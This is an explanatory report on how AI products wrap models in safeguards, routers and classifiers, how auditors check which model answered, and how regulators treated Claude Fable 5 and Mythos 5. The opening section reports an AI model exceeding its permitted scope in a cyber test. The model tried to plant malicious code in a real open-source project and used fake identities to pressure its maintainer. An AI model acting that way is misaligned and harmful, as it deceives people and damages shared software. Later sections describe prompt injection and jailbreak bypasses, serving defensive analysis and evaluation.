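In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on models including Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was commercially available in the configuration tested (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and disabled the filters against cyber misuse. The institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code.

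The incident is evidence about Fable 5, because Fable has the same weights as the model that behaved this way. It can't show how often a Fable customer would see similar conduct. Fable's cybersecurity classifiers would probably have flagged the malicious code, but perhaps only after several steps, as happened in Anthropic's exploit tests. It's harder to predict whether they would have caught the fake identities. Writing a supportive comment under an invented name doesn't look like hacking, so a classifier trained on cyberattacks might well miss it.

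The result applies more directly to the Project Glasswing partners, who received Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, although their instructions and tools differ from the institute's. To learn about Fable, the institute could repeat the scenario with the public product on a closed network and record which actions the model completes before a safeguard fires.

Switching off safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. Anthropic has described four other incidents, in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without the usual safeguards, which is standard for such evaluations. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan of its records, and found no other cases as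 severe. Testers who remove a product's safeguards have to provide their own protection, starting with a network that is disconnected from the internet.

### Safety routers and unfamiliar requests

Some products try to improve safety by sending each request to the model least likely to respond harmfully. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines how researchers evaluate such routers and finds that the usual comparison can be badly wrong when requests differ from those used to set up the router.

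Researchers normally compare a router with the best single model. LLMRouterBench, for example, picks that model by its scores on the test questions, but a company has to choose before it knows those scores. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore made two comparisons, one with the model that was safest on the test requests and one with the model that was safest on separate training requests, which is how a company would choose.

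Their main data came from HELM Safety, a public benchmark, and covered 44 models' responses to 393 requests in seven categories of harm. The researchers kept whole categories out of training and tested on those to imitate unfamiliar requests. They repeated this for groups of two, three and five models and for all 44. The table shows the average share of test requests that received a harmful response.

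| Number of models available | Safest model chosen in hindsight | Safest model chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router gave harmful responses to 8.2% of the new requests. A company that instead used the single model with the best record on other categories would have seen 11.3%, which is 3.1 points more. In each test group, at least one of the 44 available models gave no harmful responses, so the router looks 8.2 points worse than a single model chosen in hindsight, but nobody could have known in advance which model to choose.

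The unfamiliar categories account for most of this difference. When the same requests were divided at random, so that every category could appear in training, choosing the model in advance added 0.3 to 3.0 points of harm over choosing it in hindsight. When whole categories were held out, it added 4.5 to 11.3 points. Testing on randomly divided requests is therefore a poor way to simulate an attacker who comes up with a new kind of request.

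Even in the fair comparison, the router's benefit was small. In 82% to 91% of cases, it sent every new request to the same model the company would have chosen without it. The safest model overall also refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, which a test of harm alone would not measure.

These figures depend on a few categories. For pairs of models, leaving out the most extreme test group reduced the loss from choosing in advance from 4.3 points to 2.4. Only three of seven other safety datasets passed the statistical test that the researchers had fixed beforehand. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it can only favor the model chosen in hindsight.

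Routers are also limited when a model uses tools. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file, which the model reads only after the router has made its choice. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, even a perfect router that chose at the start would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points.

Defense then depends on whether the model notices the hidden instructions. An attacker who knew which model was answering could lower GPT-5.4's rate of noticing by 19.6 points. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated how this would affect a product that hands the task to another model whenever the first one notices an attack. Lowering the rate increased harm with some fallback models and reduced it with others. If the fallback resists attacks less well than the original model, the user can be better off when the original misses the attack and keeps the task. In this case, a tester has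 to run the whole system because the rate of noticing alone isn't enough to predict the product's safety.

### What a test report needs to state

Testers could prevent many of these misunderstandings by publishing a short record with each result. The example below describes an imaginary test.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and surface | June 10, 2026, through the API |
| Model | Claude Fable 5, with the full identifier the API returned |
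| Instructions and settings | No system prompt, high effort, web search off |
| Safeguards | All public classifiers on, with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Requests | 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless, in English, none used to tune the product |
| Flags | 120 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones |
| Harmful responses | 28 from Fable and 2 from Opus |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1 from Fable and 4 from Opus |
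| Grading | Two people who did not know which model had answered |

The main result would be that 3% of harmful requests got a harmful response. Readers could also use the record to calculate each model's rate: Fable gave harmful responses to 3.2% of the 880 harmful requests it answered, and Opus to 1.7% of the 120 it received. For a developer who leaves the fallback off, all 30 flagged harmless requests would have failed, raising over-refusal from 0.5% to 3.1%.

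If possible, testers should repeat the same requests with the safeguards off. The difference in results would show how much of the product's safety depends on parts that an attacker might bypass or the company might change. Outside testers usually need the company's help to do this. If they can't turn the safeguards off, they can report only on the whole product.

A test record is most useful if it includes the requests and the exact system prompt, kept private if publishing them would help attackers. When the provider revises a classifier, the testers can rerun the same requests within a day. Without the old prompt, they couldn't tell whether a change in the score came from the classifier or from their own instructions.

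## Can a user or auditor tell which model answered?

A test record is useful to a customer only if the configuration tested is the one that answers the customer, and that is hard to check from outside. A model's own statement about its identity is the weakest evidence. Notices, API records and statistical tests are better. Cryptographic or hardware proofs are the strongest, but they need the provider's cooperation.

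### Asking the model

A model can't inspect its own weights or the server it runs on, so when asked which model it is, it answers from patterns in its training text and any instructions placed before the question. Training text is full of other assistants' names and conversations, so mistakes are common. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of these mistakes, gives the example of GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In the adversarial conversations of *STEMMA* (2026), most false identity claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

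Some models do better, but only at naming their family. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials and their exact model name in none. A correct family name might expose a reseller who had replaced Claude with another company's model, but it would not reveal a fallback from Fable to Opus, since both are Claude.

A model's answer about its own identity is also easy to manipulate. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from other companies a system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA. The models then identified themselves correctly much less often, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt. An honest provider can use the same method to supply the true name. OpenAI presumably had to do this when Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model on request.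 The model then repeats the provider's claim to the user. If a router changes the model but not that line of the prompt, the answer will be wrong even though nobody meant to deceive.

Earlier messages can also mislead a model about its identity. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines how one model can take on another's identity partway through a conversation. It warns that a reseller could hide a switch between models by making it late in the conversation and keeping the first model's replies in the history. An honest fallback to another model mid-session creates similar conditions, so it is better to run an identity test in a new conversation.

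### Notices and API records

An on-screen notice is the provider's statement about its own system. A notice in the Claude app that Opus handled a question is believable, because Anthropic has little reason to invent a fallback to a weaker model. A missing notice is much weaker evidence that no switch occurred. OpenAI rerouted Codex users before it had built notices for them, and a product may display some switches and not others. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) includes a complaint from users that only detailed logs show when Claude Code delegates work to Haiku, a cheaper model.

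An API response usually includes a field with the model's name. A developer can log it for every request and have a program watch for changes, which makes it more useful than a notice that someone has to see. But the field is only text that the server's software writes, and any company that passes the response along can rewrite it. It is almost worthless as evidence when it comes from an anonymous reseller. It is more credible when it comes directly from the company that made the model, because a false name would then be a bug or a deliberate misstatement to a paying customer.

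Even a truthful field leaves out most of the configuration, including the system prompt and the reasoning effort.

### A statistical test, step by step

An auditor who doesn't trust the provider's labels can compare the product's answers with those of a trusted copy of the named model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the best-known method for this.

1. The auditor chooses a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation.
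2. The auditor sends the prompts repeatedly to the service and to the reference copy, with the same settings. Ten answers per prompt give 250 from each. Models choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary, and the test compares the two patterns of variation.
3. The auditor measures how similar any two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they match, and then calculates a distance between the two sets:

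distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

4. The auditor mixes all the answers, relabels them at random as "reference" or "service", and calculates the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If 5% or fewer of the random labelings give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

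If the same model with the same settings produced both sets of answers, an answer should resemble those in the other set about as much as those in its own, and the distance between the sets will be close to zero.

Suppose a single prompt asks for the name of a fruit. The reference copy answers apple three times and pear once, while the service answers pear three times and apple once. Half of the pairs of answers within each set match, and 6 of the 16 pairs across the two sets match, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375, or 0.25. But 34 of the 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two groups of four give a distance at least that large, so the result could easily be chance. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one in 10,000 random divisions into equal groups would give a distance as large as the real one.

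In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had altered a model, for example by quantizing it (storing its weights with less precision to save money). It almost always detected that someone had replaced the model with a different one, unless both were Llama models, in which case the chance could fall to about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed.)

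A difference doesn't prove that a company used another model, because quantization, watermarks and errors in handling the settings can also cause one. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, yet its sample answers looked like less varied Llama answers. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the models. Even with random word selection switched off, the answers never matched exactly.

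### When only some answers come from another model

A provider that replaces only some answers is much harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a quantized model with 80% from the original, the equality test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest service. They also note that a provider could recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

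*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for detecting when a provider uses a substitute model for only some answers. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's unusual settings make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the auditor first adjusts for any batch-wide shift. If a substitute wrote some of the answers, a few will still be very surprising after the adjustment, and the auditor counts those.

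This test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 comparisons, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting, with 200 requests, that a substitute model had written 10% of the answers. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted and recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected none of the mixtures the researchers tried it on.

Detection is least reliable when the substitute is closely related to the claimed model. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced a tenth of the answers from its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, the chance of detection ranged from zero to 69%, depending on the settings and on which company served the older model. A provider that wants to save money without being noticed would probably choose a closely related model.

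### Resellers

The clearest evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from, often in countries the developers don't serve. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the services.

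The researchers checked eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged services that ran the advertised model 3% of the time, so false alarms would account for at most about one of the 11 failures. It missed 5% of substitutions, and the equality test missed 18.67%.

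Benchmark scores were a poor substitute for these checks. One service's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, which scored within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions. Conversely, a customer who had confirmed a model's identity could still get a much worse product. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint but answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

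Auditors of resellers have an advantage because they can use the developer's official API as a reference. *KBF* (2026) compares how models recall facts at the edge of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes further by estimating what share of the answers a reseller has replaced.

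### Closed models and rare switches

Checking the official API itself is harder. The developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 don't publish the weights, so an outsider can't run a reference copy. Without one, an auditor can't use the test in *API-TAIL* or compare the probabilities the model assigned to each token, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest software evidence where a provider reveals them. An auditor can compare today's answers with last month's, but a difference shows only that something changed.

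The number of answers needed depends on how rare the switch is. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. Some answers are "tells", meaning that the claimed model would hardly ever give them. The number of answers an auditor needs in order to see at least one tell is

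answers needed = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the switch, ε is the share of answers that come from the substitute, and q is the share of the substitute's answers that are tells. The table uses δ = 5% and assumes q = 50%. The last column shows the highest rate at which the claimed model can produce tells itself if the auditor wants to accuse an honest service no more than 5% of the time.

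| Share of answers from the substitute | Answers needed | Tells allowed from the claimed model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 in 120 |
| 10% | 60 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1% | 600 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.03% | about 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

For many pairs of commercial models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin needed roughly 64 answers to distinguish an honest service from one that replaced 5% of its answers, and 8 when it replaced 40%. They excluded 54 of 272 pairs as too hard to tell apart, many of them closely related models. When two models rarely produce answers that clearly identify them, the number of answers needed grows with the square of how rare the switch is, so a switch that is 100 times rarer takes about 10,000 times as many answers to detect.

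The last row corresponds to the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard in Fable 5 to affect. Even 20,000 requests for random digits would not have detected that safeguard, because it responded only to work on frontier models. When a switch depends on the topic, ε is zero for every other topic. An auditor who guessed the right topic and sent only requests about it could in principle detect the switch with the six answers in the first row.

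That auditor would still need something to compare the answers with. To detect a fallback to Opus 4.8, an outsider could collect answers from Opus, which Anthropic also sold separately, and check whether Fable's answers to sensitive questions resembled them. Outsiders couldn't make the same comparison when Anthropic had altered Fable with a steering vector, because nobody outside the company could query the altered version separately.

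### Cryptographic and hardware proof

A cryptographic proof would let a provider show, without revealing a model's weights, that those weights produced a given answer. It requires no trust in the provider, but it takes far too much computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. A chat model is far larger and makes a prediction for every token.

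Hardware attestation is more practical. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that protects programs and data from outside changes. The chip computes a short code, called a hash, from the software and weights it has loaded, and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one. Cai and colleagues tested this on one chip with a small Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to show the first word.

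With this method, the user has to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. It could work for closed models too. If a safety tester recorded the hash of the model it examined, customers could confirm that they were getting the same weights without ever seeing them. For a product like ChatGPT, however, the signed code would also have to cover the router, the classifiers and the system prompt, or the provider could change those without changing the model's hash. Outsiders would also need to be able to inspect enough of the software to know what the hash stands for.

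### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Answers can get worse even when the provider doesn't intend to change the model. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that an August 29 change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers caused more requests to be misrouted, and that the share peaked at 16% two days later.

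About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouted requests never rose above 0.18% of the total. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic took about four weeks to open an incident. According to its status report, *Model output quality* (2025), this fault ended on September 4, and the whole incident, which included two other faults, closed on September 17. Willison's post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations had not captured the decline users described, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the cause. Anthropic said detailed user reports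 had helped isolate the bugs, and it denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

An outside auditor would have struggled too. The model name in the API response would have been correct, since customers were getting Sonnet 4. If half of the misrouted answers had been recognizable, an auditor would have needed about 750 answers to be 95% sure of seeing one in early August. This assumes each request has an independent chance of being misrouted. With sticky routing, all 750 requests from one account might have gone to the right servers.

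Full access doesn't guarantee a quick diagnosis either. In spring 2026, Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, partly because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

### Guarantees about how a model is run

When outsiders can't detect a switch, they have to rely on the company's promises. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* bases its proposals on this reasoning. (Inference means running a trained model to produce answers.) Besides the pledge against hidden interventions and the "system spec", it suggests a simpler step: a company could declare that its existing model spec or constitution applies with equal weight to any deployed system built on the model.

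One objection to disclosure is that visible safeguards are easier to probe, which is the reason Anthropic gave for hiding one of its own. A company could reduce this risk by disclosing the restricted subjects and every fallback while keeping its thresholds and training examples secret, but attackers would still learn from the notices. Still, the objection is a weaker defense of secrecy than it seems, because Anthropic already notifies users when it flags a question about biology, where it fears the worst misuse. It evidently thinks a visible safeguard can be strong enough.

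The pledge may also be too broad. Read literally, its ban on undisclosed interventions that "degrade or alter answers" includes an experiment on a few accounts, a safety note added to a conversation about suicide, and a lower effort setting for free users. If a company had to announce all of these prominently, readers might miss the few that matter. A narrower pledge against secretly making answers worse or slanting them would be easier to keep, but an auditor would have to judge the company's intentions.

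Enforcement is the hardest problem. Disclosure makes some checks much easier, because an auditor who knows which subjects trigger a switch can test only those subjects. It doesn't help detect an intervention aimed at one person or political group, because no number of requests from the auditor's own account would trigger it. Finding such an intervention would take access to the company's internal records, hardware attestation that covered the software around the model, or an employee willing to report it.

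## Do laws and regulators judge the model or the product?

Most AI rules in the EU and the US apply to models or to the companies that train them, though the EU also regulates the systems built on models. The rules treat guardrails mainly as a way to reduce a model's risk, so a company that replaces a guardrail seldom has to treat the result as a new model, though it may have to update its documents. But in June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in a dispute that was largely about its guardrails.

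### The EU's two definitions

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can form part of many applications. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT is therefore a system, and its router and classifiers are parts of it.

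Counting the models inside a product is harder, because EU law doesn't necessarily treat each set of weights as a separate model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and includes later development by the same provider. A fast model and a thinking model trained from the same base could therefore be one model under EU law, even though users get different answers depending on which one the router picks.

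Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, inform developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Duties for a system fall mainly on its supplier. OpenAI has both model and system duties for ChatGPT, but a firm that builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's API is responsible for that tool.

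Suppliers of chat systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This rule doesn't require them to name the model, so a switch like the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would not breach it.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rule on telling people about AI took effect in August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

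### Safeguards in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, but signatories have to consider the software around a model when they assess the model's risks, because that software affects how well their safeguards work.

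The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. Anthropic can therefore use Fable's classifiers as part of its argument under the Code that the risk from the underlying model is acceptable. Signatories make this argument in a Safety and Security Model Report, which they submit to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models.

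### A worked case: new classifier, new fallback, same weights

Suppose a provider has signed the Code and sells an assistant built on a model with systemic risk. Without changing the model's weights, the provider replaces the output classifier and switches flagged requests to a newer model.

The assistant's main model is not a new model, because the provider has done no further training on it. The new classifier is unlikely to be a general-purpose model, since it only sorts text. If the newer fallback model is already on the EU market, it has its own documentation. Otherwise, the provider has to prepare that documentation before using the model.

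| Document | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Nothing |
| Technical documentation of the model | Revise any description of the surrounding software |
| Information for developers | Revise it if the API uses the classifier or the fallback |
| Copyright measures | Check them if the old classifier also blocked copied text |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Revise it if the change materially undermines the argument that the risk is acceptable |
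| File for a high-risk system, if the product is one | Check whether the change is a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment |

The entry for the Model Report matters most. Suppose the old classifier missed 2% of requests for help with a weapon, and the provider had argued that this was low enough. That argument still holds if the new classifier misses 1%, but probably not if it misses 6%, in which case the provider would have to reassess the risk. The provider can't know how the new classifier compares without testing both on the same requests.

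The deadline is less clear. Under the Code, a signatory must finish the revision before release if a deliberate change to the model made it necessary, but it's debatable whether a new classifier changes "the model". A careful provider would finish the revision before release either way. For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months anyway, so the AI Office should eventually learn of the change.

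The provider also has to test the new fallback on tasks handed over partway, which the newer model's own report may not cover.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

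The law leaves much of that judgment to the companies. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to report. It could reasonably decide that a new classifier doesn't modify the model. But it must follow its own framework, so if the framework promises a certain kind of classifier and the company drops it, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

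SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but bypassing a guardrail is not enough to count as one. The harms the law covers include death, injury and catastrophe. Amazon reported in June 2026 that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but that bypass would probably not have qualified.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed writing both laws and an Illinois bill into federal law and then barring states from setting their own rules.

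*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. California's law already does this in part, since the framework belongs to the company. A duty on the developer can cover a router or a classifier without requiring anyone to decide whether a change creates a new model. Lawmakers would still have to decide which changes are important enough to report.

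### The US executive order on early access

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, requires agencies to create a classified process to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not impose mandatory licensing.

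The part of the order on frontier models doesn't mention safeguards. On a literal reading, the assessment would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike because they have the same weights, and a new classifier would not require another assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that the scheme could miss risks if developers don't take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger for review should also take account of material changes after training and how a company releases a model. That would come closer to assessing the product.

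### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that on June 11, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House of concerns that people could bypass Fable's guardrails. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said Amazon was responding to a request for feedback. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

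On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. Just Security explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. This one required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both products for everyone but kept its other models available.

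Officials gave reasons that concerned the guardrails, the company, and who might get the model. Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence could use or obtain the models. The officials who spoke to Cai and Haslett doubted that the guardrails were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

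Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no company could release a new model.

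The public can't fully settle this disagreement. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that the bypass gave access to much more serious abilities, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but said that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Other researchers could check that specific claim if they had the report, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. The government has not published its own evidence.

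### Is using a model an export?

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as naming "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Export law mostly concerns the transfer of goods, software and technology. The obvious technology here would be the weights, but customers of either product receive only answers from Anthropic's servers.

Under the department's theory, giving a foreign national access to the model "releases" it, and that release counts as an export even in the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a considerable stretch. The department itself had said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best argument is that a rival who trains a model on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, obtains part of the technology. The essay replies that people can also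 reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

Mayer Brown adds that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that these opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals from all countries.

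On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### How the products came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On June 26, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had reviewed the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards in place. This second letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable, so for four days the government allowed approved users to have Mythos 5 while keeping the more restricted version from the public. It was judging who would use the product as well as what the model could do.

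On June 30, another letter ended the license requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on July 1 with the new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think that the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government required a withdrawal.

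The order named the models, but the published remedy changed a classifier layer around Fable. Anthropic announced no change to the weights, so the same model was subject to export controls on June 29 and free of them on July 1. The published accounts don't establish how much the classifier influenced the decision to lift the controls, and Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on future releases.

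The 99% figure applies to one technique, so readers can't use it to predict how the classifier will do against a different one. Even with that technique, if 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the information from those rare successes isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors accounts for repeated attempts.

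The remedy also addresses only one of the government's stated reasons. A better classifier makes Fable harder to misuse, but it does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights.

Anthropic's new commitments fit the way the product works more closely than the executive order does. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised government testers early access to the safeguards as well as the models. It also promised to share new safeguards built in response to significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides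 had no agreed way to say how serious the bypass was.

### Criticism of the process

Six days after the withdrawal, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick from two Democratic and two Republican members of the House. The members asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Their questions concern the order's main weakness, which is that restricting Fable alone protected very little if weaker, publicly sold models could do the same thing.

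Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds, and noted that the administration's poor relations with Anthropic made the motive hard to judge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary scheme was really a compulsory approval system. On the day that paper was published, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

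Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) is the longest critique. Conner concedes that action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to secret power without rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. An official could in principle give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other without anyone outside knowing.

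*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, noted that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company must return to the government when it changes a guardrail. A company that wants to loosen an overcautious classifier, as Anthropic did in August and September, needs to know this as much as a company releasing a new model does.

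### Undisclosed switching and consumer law

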